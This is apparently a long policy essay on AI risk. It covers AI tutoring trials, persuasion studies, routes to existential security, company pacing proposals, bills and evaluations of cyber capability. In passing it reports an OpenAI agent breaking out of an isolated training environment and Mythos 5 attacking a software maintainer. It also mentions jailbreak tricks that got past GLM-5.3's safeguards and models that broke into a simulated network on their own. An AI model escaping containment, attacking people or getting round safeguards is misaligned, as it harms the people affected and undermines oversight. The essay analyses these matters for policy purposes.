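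The third trial found harm. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical evidence.

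Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access to the tutor ever used it. If the whole effect came from those students, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations each, which is hard to believe. Access might have changed the behaviour of students who never used it, for example by making them feel free to use outside chatbots. But chance or differences between instructors seem at least as likely as explanations, so this trial is weak evidence that AI tutors damage learning.

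The design of AI teaching tools probably matters a great deal. Only two instructors in the university trial ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers tools that instructors built for their own courses, and many of these tools coached students without giving away the solution.

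A society's ability to correct mistakes depends on what people can do after they lose access to AI. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that AI improves students' work while they have access to it, but has mixed effects when they are tested without it. They found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence, none of which measured effects on students in American schools. By November, an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had raised the count to 52, including five new studies of AI tools for students in American schools.

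None of this shows that professionals are losing their skills. A student learning less algebra is different from an engineer forgetting how to read a network log. Still, a profession could lose a skill if experienced people got out of practice or if employers stopped training replacements. The payroll data on young American workers may partly reflect a cut in training. A person who never gets a junior analyst's job cannot become the older engineer who reads the original logs. A decline caused by less training would be hard to notice, because the remaining experts would perform as well as ever until they retired.

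### Reliance on AI for advice and company

People who rely on AI may stop checking it, and people who turn to it for company may put less effort into their relationships with other people. The evidence for the first concern is mostly descriptive. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who seemed to follow AI-written scripts. They were relying on AI heavily, but that does not show they had become worse at deciding for themselves.

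There is even less evidence about emotional reliance. Fesler and colleagues report that causal research on AI in schools has hardly examined students' emotional and social development, even as young people increasingly use AI companions outside school. Many respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey predicted that people who spend their time with agreeable machines will lose patience and empathy. One respondent, the law professor Fernando Barrio, expected people in places with fragile public institutions to turn to AI because no human help was available. He wrote that this might help them cope but could also deepen isolation and erode trust.

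If Barrio is right, a survey finding heavy use of AI companions in such places would not show that AI had weakened social ties, because the ties might already have been weak. A trial could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some people access to a companion and measuring how much time they later spent with friends, how lonely they felt and whether they could stop using it. Even such a trial would not show whether a whole society had become less able to cooperate.

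### The case that AI improves public reasoning

Persuasive AI can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for it or against it. Both versions substantially changed average belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants trusted AI more after talking to the version that promoted the theory.

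Other results from these experiments were more encouraging. Large changes in belief were more common when the system argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one. Arguing against a conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on them. Instructing the system to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

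Political opponents may also listen more readily to AI than to each other. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and less hostile to those who held it, when they thought the argument came from AI. This could reduce polarisation, but it would also make people easier to mislead if the AI was wrong.

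Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and that people could be better informed if AI's claims were more accurate than the political messages they replaced. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The optimistic case is therefore plausible, but it depends on how models are instructed. The same model can inform or mislead, and listeners are not good at telling which it is doing. Developers can make a large difference by requiring accuracy, and they could also build tools that help groups reason together. But a company or government that wants to mislead people will not voluntarily require accuracy, so independent audits of what chatbots tell people look more dependable than promises.

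### Whether the damage can be undone

Researchers have measured short-term changes in opinion, belief in conspiracies, trust in AI and students' results. Claims about the collapse of shared reality, the loss of professional skill and the weakening of social ties are inferences from those findings or from expert opinion.

None of the measured harms looks irreversible. Most of the persuasion wore off within months, and Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the increase in conspiracy belief. Students who fall behind can catch up. Professional skills would take longer to rebuild, because someone has to teach them. If it takes 15 years to train an expert and the last ones retire before anyone notices the shortage, a country could be without experts for most of a generation. Trust in institutions may take even longer to return, although no experiment described above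 has tested that.

A temporary decline can do permanent damage if a catastrophe happens before society recovers. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century implies a risk of about 3.5% over 20 years. If social degradation doubled the yearly risk during those years, it would be 7.0%. The extra 3.5 percentage points would use up about a third of a 10% risk budget meant to last a thousand years, even if people later regained all the skill and trust they had lost.

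## Comparing routes to existential security

Better-trained analysts, trusted agencies and accurate chatbots would all lower existential risk, but they do not amount to a theory of victory, a plan for keeping it low. Convergence Analysis compares three routes. A moratorium stops AI development beyond some limit. An AI-backed enforcer is an AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Defensive acceleration speeds up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers.

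### Five tests for a theory of victory

Convergence's tests cover both the end state and the strategy for reaching it. The end state must keep existential risk negligible for a very long time and leave future options open. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out hoping that every leading AI company will voluntarily stop work immediately. It must also consist of actions people can take. An unexpected technical barrier might halt AI progress and make everyone safer, but nobody can work towards one. Finally, the strategy should be robust, meaning it works whether transformative AI arrives soon or late, whether progress is sudden or gradual, and whether alignment is easy or hard.

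| Test | Moratorium | AI-backed enforcer | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting security | Strong while it holds, but better algorithms make it harder to enforce | Strong if the enforcer has the right aims; otherwise it may be the catastrophe | Depends on defence staying ahead of attack indefinitely |
| Optionality | Good, because people can lift it later | Poor, because nobody may be able to correct a mistake in its design | Good, because it postpones dangerous technologies without ruling them out |
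| Plausibility | Doubtful, because rivals must all give up a possible advantage | Doubtful until developers solve alignment | Moderate, because one country or company can start alone |
| Clear prescriptions | Good: track chips, limit training, inspect data centres | Poor: who builds it, when, and on whose behalf? | Mixed: fund defence, but nobody can always tell which technologies favour it |
| Robustness | Most useful if alignment is very hard; weak if dangerous AI soon becomes cheap | Fails if alignment is hard | Best if progress is gradual and alignment fairly easy |

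Convergence did not choose between the routes. Most of these verdicts follow its discussion, but it said much less about robustness, so the verdicts in that row go beyond what it said.

Since no route passes every test, a robust plan may be a set of conditional choices. As an invented example, suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A moratorium has a 40% chance of success either way, while defensive acceleration has a 70% chance if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each route succeeds 40% of the time on average, but a government that could find out how hard alignment was before choosing would succeed 55% of the time. The example shows why research into the difficulty of alignment is valuable even to people who already favour one route.

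### What a moratorium would have to control

The argument for a moratorium is that people cannot lose control of a system nobody has built. They could keep using existing AI and lift the moratorium once they had reliable safeguards. But a moratorium would not protect them from nuclear war or natural pandemics, and they would lose any help more advanced AI might have given against those dangers.

A treaty could limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Few companies make the necessary chips, so inspectors could track the chips from factory to data centre and check what their owners use them for. But better algorithms let people train equally capable systems with less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually become too lenient.

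For example, suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today and better algorithms halve this number every year. A powerful home computer might perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. After five years of progress, 1,000 such computers could train the system within a year. After 15 years, a single computer could do it. If the requirement fell by two thirds every year, these waits would shorten to about three and nine years. Memory limits and the difficulty of linking many computers together, which are left out of this calculation, would give inspectors more time.

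A ten-year moratorium could therefore focus mostly on data centres. Unless algorithmic progress reached a natural limit, a permanent one would also have to restrict research on algorithms, or governments would eventually have to control ordinary computers. That degree of surveillance would be very useful to a tyrant, so a long enough moratorium could threaten the optionality it was supposed to protect.

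Limits on training computation may already fail to cover important systems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far fewer. California's 2025 AI transparency law uses the same figure as its threshold for a frontier model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that many laws are based on the assumption that AI improves mainly through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Companies can also improve AI in other ways, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

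### What nuclear arms control suggests

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States could make nuclear weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr had already tried to prevent an arms race. He interested President Roosevelt in cooperating with the Soviet Union, but failed after a bad meeting with Winston Churchill. Albert Einstein called for a world government, and at one point so did Edward Teller, who is best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb.

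Convergence points out that nuclear weapons became an existential risk only with hydrogen bombs and much larger arsenals, so a treaty signed after Hiroshima could still have prevented that risk. Similarly, a moratorium on AI could still work after companies have built powerful systems, if it begins before anyone builds one that people cannot control.

Later arms control agreements reduced the danger from nuclear weapons but did not make the world existentially secure. The nuclear powers stopped testing ever larger bombs and reduced their stockpiles, and most countries never acquired nuclear weapons. But Pakistan and North Korea have tested them since the Cold War, and the countries that already had large arsenals kept enough weapons to cause a global catastrophe.

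An AI treaty would be harder than a nuclear one in several ways. Nuclear weapons have only one use, whereas AI could also bring medicines and profits, so countries would give up much more by stopping. Making a bomb takes large facilities that satellites can often spot, but anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it almost for free. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned world opinion against nuclear weapons without ending civilization, but there may be no comparable warning before an AI system permanently escapes control.

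In one respect, an AI treaty is easier to reach than a nuclear arms treaty. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a superintelligence might take over the government that built it, so even the country in the lead may want everyone to stop.

### A single AI-backed enforcer

In an essay shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to make other countries disarm or join an alliance under its leadership. He accepted that this might require one or two wars, which he expected to be short. An AI-backed enforcer would work similarly, with the first country or company to build a sufficiently powerful system using it to stop everyone else from building one.

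Several powers could instead create an enforcer together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers a global enforcement agency equipped with advanced AI. Such an agency could hold every country to a treaty, which would remove the main weakness of a moratorium. The economist Samuel Hammond discusses a similar idea in *AI and Leviathan*, a series of essays named after Thomas Hobbes's term for an all-powerful sovereign. Hammond prefers a "bounded" leviathan that people could still control. Human control would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also let malicious or foolish people misuse the enforcer or switch it off.

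Both versions depend on solving alignment first. Convergence proposes a rule for comparing the enforcer with a moratorium: reject the enforcer if it is more likely to have the wrong aims than a moratorium is to succeed. This rule compares the wrong quantities. Let p be the chance that the enforcer has catastrophically wrong aims, m the chance that a moratorium succeeds, and f the chance that a failed moratorium leads to catastrophe. Judged only by the risk of catastrophe, the enforcer is safer if:

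p < (1 − m) × f

Suppose p is 30%, m is 20% and f is 50%. Convergence's rule rejects the enforcer because 30% is more than 20%. But the moratorium carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, so the enforcer is safer. If m were 50%, the moratorium would carry a 25% risk and be the better choice.

This corrected rule still overrates the enforcer, because it ignores what the enforcer's owners might do with it. Even a perfectly aligned system could keep them in power permanently. A low value for p also seems hard to justify now. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems. Governments can replace a moratorium with an enforcer later if alignment research succeeds, but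 they may never be able to go back from an enforcer to a moratorium.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, introduced the term "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay. He argued for supporting technologies that favour defenders and discouraging those that favour attackers. The idea grew out of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed in 2022. People may be able to influence the order in which they invent technologies, even if they will eventually invent every possible one.

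The order in which AI capabilities arrive can matter more than how quickly they arrive. Suppose criminals will get an AI tool for hacking into power stations in 12 months, and engineers will get a tool for repairing the weaknesses it exploits in 14 months, leaving the stations exposed for two months. If a government grant brings the repair tool forward by three months, engineers will have it a month before the criminals get theirs.

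Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI itself and identifies three groups of useful tools. One group, epistemic tools, helps people understand their situation and includes forecasting systems, fact-checkers, and systems that help with moral and philosophical questions. A forecasting system with a strong public record might lead two rival governments to expect the same consequences from a new technology, making it easier for them to agree on a response.

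Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search through far more possible deals than human diplomats have time for. Countries often refuse inspections for fear of revealing other secrets, but an AI arms inspector could examine a secret data centre and report only whether its owner had broken a treaty. This could make a moratorium much more plausible.

Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research, protecting models from theft or detecting dangerous viruses. Forethought thinks automation could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that mainly requires enough computing power. That depends on whether people can check the results, because a misaligned research assistant might produce convincing work that made its successors less safe.

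Forethought suggests four ways to speed up the development of these tools. For a treaty-inspection tool, for example, developers could collect examples of honest and falsified data-centre records and create a test of how well a system tells them apart. They could also build software around an existing model that lets it search those records and keep track of its findings. AI companies or governments could give the project more computing power. Finally, the tool's supporters could work on obstacles outside AI, for example by persuading rival governments to trust the tool before they need it.

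An advantage of this approach is that work can start without a global agreement. Forethought recommends that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on it now, but warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power. Tools that make commitments binding could encourage countries to extort one another with credible threats, or let people make commitments before they understand them.

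This route has the most difficulty providing lasting security, because defenders must keep stopping attacks. Even a defence that stops 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once in 100 independent attempts. That may be tolerable for bank fraud but not for attacks that could each kill most of humanity. Defence also helps less if it relies on AI systems that share the attacker's aims. Private companies will not necessarily make the tools society needs most, so governments would have to pay for them. Governments might also have to ban some offensive technologies, and if a ban had to be international, it would face many of the same difficulties as a moratorium.

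Convergence suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another route than alone. A temporary moratorium would combine well with it, since the moratorium would give defenders time to prepare and their work would make the moratorium safer to lift.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that rivals may force one another to slow down even without a treaty. They expect great powers to sabotage any country that tries to build superintelligence alone, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks their argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

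| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he does not need to, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier claims being true. The result is still sensitive to his guesses, and would be 15% if each probability were ten percentage points lower.

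China might doubt the first claim because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. It might also expect to catch up by stealing or copying American models. If it did feel threatened, it would probably begin with cyberattacks or by hiring criminals to cut cables, and consider missile strikes only later. Starting small would show the United States that the threats were serious while leaving time to negotiate. But nobody has defined how much AI progress is too much, so the United States could advance in steps too small to seem worth a war. It could also move its computers underground.

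Deterrence would have to hold for as long as it took to develop superintelligence safely. If it had a 3% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of a breakdown within 20 years would be 46%. A breakdown could lead to a secret rush to superintelligence or to nuclear war.

Preparing for deterrence can also undermine the other routes. Delaney notes that someone who favoured deterrence might leave data centres less than fully secure, so that rivals could see inside them and disable them without bombing. The same weakness would make it easier to steal the models, and Forethought wants better security to prevent such theft. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack without making theft easier. Research on verification helps whether or not one favours deterrence, because two countries that can check on each other have less reason to attack or race in secret.

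Threatened sabotage is better understood as a way to pressure two countries into slowing down together than as a route to existential security. Even if it worked, they would still need to decide what to do with the time they gained.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Some opponents of an AI race argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, is also a reason not to race. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack before that country succeeds. Rushing also makes a country more likely to build a misaligned system, which could disempower the winner along with everyone else.

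Whether this argument works depends on the size of those risks. Suppose the United States values sole control of an aligned superintelligence at 1 and an equal share at 0.5. If it races, it has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophic war. If it avoids war, there is a 60% chance that the first superintelligence is aligned and a 70% chance that the United States builds it. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If a joint slowdown has a 90% chance of ending well, it is worth 0.45, so racing is a mistake. But if racing had a 95% chance of avoiding war and a 90% chance of producing aligned AI, it would be worth about 0.60, and a selfish government would prefer to race.

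Even a government that prefers the joint slowdown may race if it expects the other side to cheat, because stopping alone could leave it with almost nothing. So the argument that racing is self-defeating shows at most that both countries would gain from an agreement. Each also needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

### Anthropic's delay and proposed waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. His strategy combines defensive uses of AI with a slower pace, government oversight, export controls and some cooperation with China.

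Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

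The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median estimate at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research, so it can use the time to make the eventual run more effective.

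Amodei also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with about the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Governments could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) had compared such oversight to the testing of aircraft.

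For the first 60 to 90 days, the speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build one generation after another without human understanding or involvement. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has begun its own experiment with a 14-day wait. If it continued, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

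These measures would give one company time to improve its security, and the proposed law would let outsiders see more of what companies do, but they would not produce lasting security. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume cautiously only if the talks failed. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. A country with a lead of nearly a year might manage almost alone if the research needs one extra year, but it would have to involve China if the research needs five.

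Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract employees and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying near the front, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals without being in the lead, though he thinks it has less influence than a leader would.

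### OpenAI's proposed limits and how to measure them

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic's delay became public, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The proposal resembles a moratorium with a movable threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

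Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always had to choose between eight equally likely words would have a perplexity of eight. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures the week before and proposed common limits based partly on them.

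Loss has an advantage over training computation because it measures a result rather than an input. If a company finds a more efficient algorithm, its model's loss falls even though it uses no more chips. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR made this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but was unsure whether perplexity was exactly the right measure.

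Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but raises three objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, first points out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists some of the figures:

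| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

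Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Finally, he argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater alignment risks. In addition, each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Companies would need a common test before they could agree on a limit.

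Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but they may be harder to measure, and companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

If every leading company joined, OpenAI's proposed limits could give people time to learn how to monitor each new level of AI. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit could be urgent, since AISI has found that oversight is already becoming harder. But the proposal does not specify where the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't. When one of its agents broke out of an isolated training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped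 work on its strongest models, which by its own account put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Companies following a voluntary limit would face that disadvantage repeatedly, and some would eventually refuse to accept it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national moratorium, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in Congress in September 2026. The act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

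The bill has clearer requirements and stronger penalties than the companies' proposals, but its main definition is very broad. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some existing models may qualify. Regulators would have to decide how wide the range must be, and companies might spend years challenging their decisions in court.

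An American ban alone would not keep the world safe. If Chinese developers remained 6 to 12 months behind and continued at the same pace, they would reach the forbidden level within a year after American companies would have. They might take longer if they depended on copying American advances. The sponsors recognise this problem, and the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

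Although the ban is meant to be permanent, a later Congress could repeal it. This answers the worry that humanity might cut itself off from advanced AI forever, but it also means the protection could disappear after one election. For now, the bill matters mainly as a statement of what some politicians want. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

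### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to accept that people must always keep control over AI systems. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate the Manchester Compact. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

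The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could involve the countries whose cooperation matters most. Incident reports would also be useful on any route, because they could warn defenders of new attacks, show regulators whether a limit was working and help researchers estimate how hard alignment is. But a principle that humans must stay in control does not specify which systems are banned, so every leading company could endorse it without changing what it does.

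G20 declarations are not legally binding, so at first the compact would probably create shared expectations and better information without limiting AI development. The independent checks could become more important than the principle. If inspectors from one country could confirm what another country's data centres were doing, governments would have part of what they need to enforce a moratorium, and less reason to race or sabotage each other. If each government inspected only its own companies, the compact might make AI products safer but would give rival countries little reason to slow down.

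## Building resilience: what to protect, and in what order

Governments may fail to agree on limits for AI, and even a successful agreement may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Resilience policy means assuming the capability will spread and trying to reduce the harm that follows.

### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages from the creation of an AI capability to the damage it does. First, a developer creates the capability. It then spreads to more users. In the third stage, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident. If nothing stops them, an initial harm follows, such as a break-in at a company. The last stage is the wider impact, such as lost lives or a weaker national defence.

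Most policy on advanced AI acts on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later stages adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. Criminal penalties count as avoidance, even though courts impose them afterwards, because their main purpose is to deter future offenders.

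Climate policymakers similarly distinguish between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. About 27% of climate finance goes to preparation.

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on the early stages to become less effective as AI gets cheaper, just as a fixed limit on training computation would. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Safeguards also fail because some developers leave them out, users can remove them, and models can leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers. Restrictions that do work also block beneficial uses, since a model trained without virology to keep it from helping terrorists can't help doctors with it.

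### Three chances to stop one attack

Spear phishing is fraud by personalised email. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to staff at an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's systems and sells secret designs to a foreign state. That state then copies the weapon or learns how to defeat it.

The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can help by making punishment more likely. To defend against the attack, the company can train staff to recognise fraudulent emails, install software that flags them, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, each of whom needs a colleague's approval to open them. The approval rule is probably the strongest of these defences because it still works after somebody has been fooled.

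Nobody can get the files back from the thief, but there are ways to make them less useful. The company could have kept some false documents among the real ones, so the buyer would not know which to trust. Building a weapon also takes practical knowledge that designs leave out, so the government could make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the buyer.

Suppose criminals make 200 such attempts a year against an industry, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The yearly loss is $20 million. AI then makes convincing emails so cheap that criminals make 2,000 attempts, and the loss rises to $200 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to:

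1,000 × 1% × $2.5 million = $25 million

Together, three moderate improvements almost cancel a tenfold increase in attempts. To achieve the same reduction, defence alone would have to stop seven of every eight attacks that now succeed. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because AI may also raise the success rate by making each email more convincing.

### How long the adaptation window is

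The adaptation window is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. In cybersecurity, researchers estimate it by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can watch for misuse and ban customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can never withdraw it.

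In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap may therefore be longer for complete attacks than for individual skills, though AISI treats the evidence from simulated networks as weaker.

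In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 article from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry used a separate index to score the next version, GLM-5.3. The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Assessment | Open-weight models tested | Time behind closed models |
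|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot's release of its model's weights in November. Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer in AISI's July incident. Within months of its release, anyone with enough computing power could run a model of similar ability.

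The need for computing power delays some attackers, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year.

These figures can overstate or understate how long defenders have to prepare. Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a closed one, bypass its safeguards or buy access from an illegal reseller. But defenders have more time if a developer gives them access to its model before release.

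Anthropic gave them such access in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to trusted organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too could build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Barry's estimate is slightly more reassuring. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 at the level of models from January or February, slightly behind Mythos Preview.

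### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive research. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, as it had with its earlier test networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

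GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both Astra models tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

The task was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The test is therefore better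 evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold in a network than of whether it can break in from outside. It provides little evidence about whether human defenders would have noticed in time.

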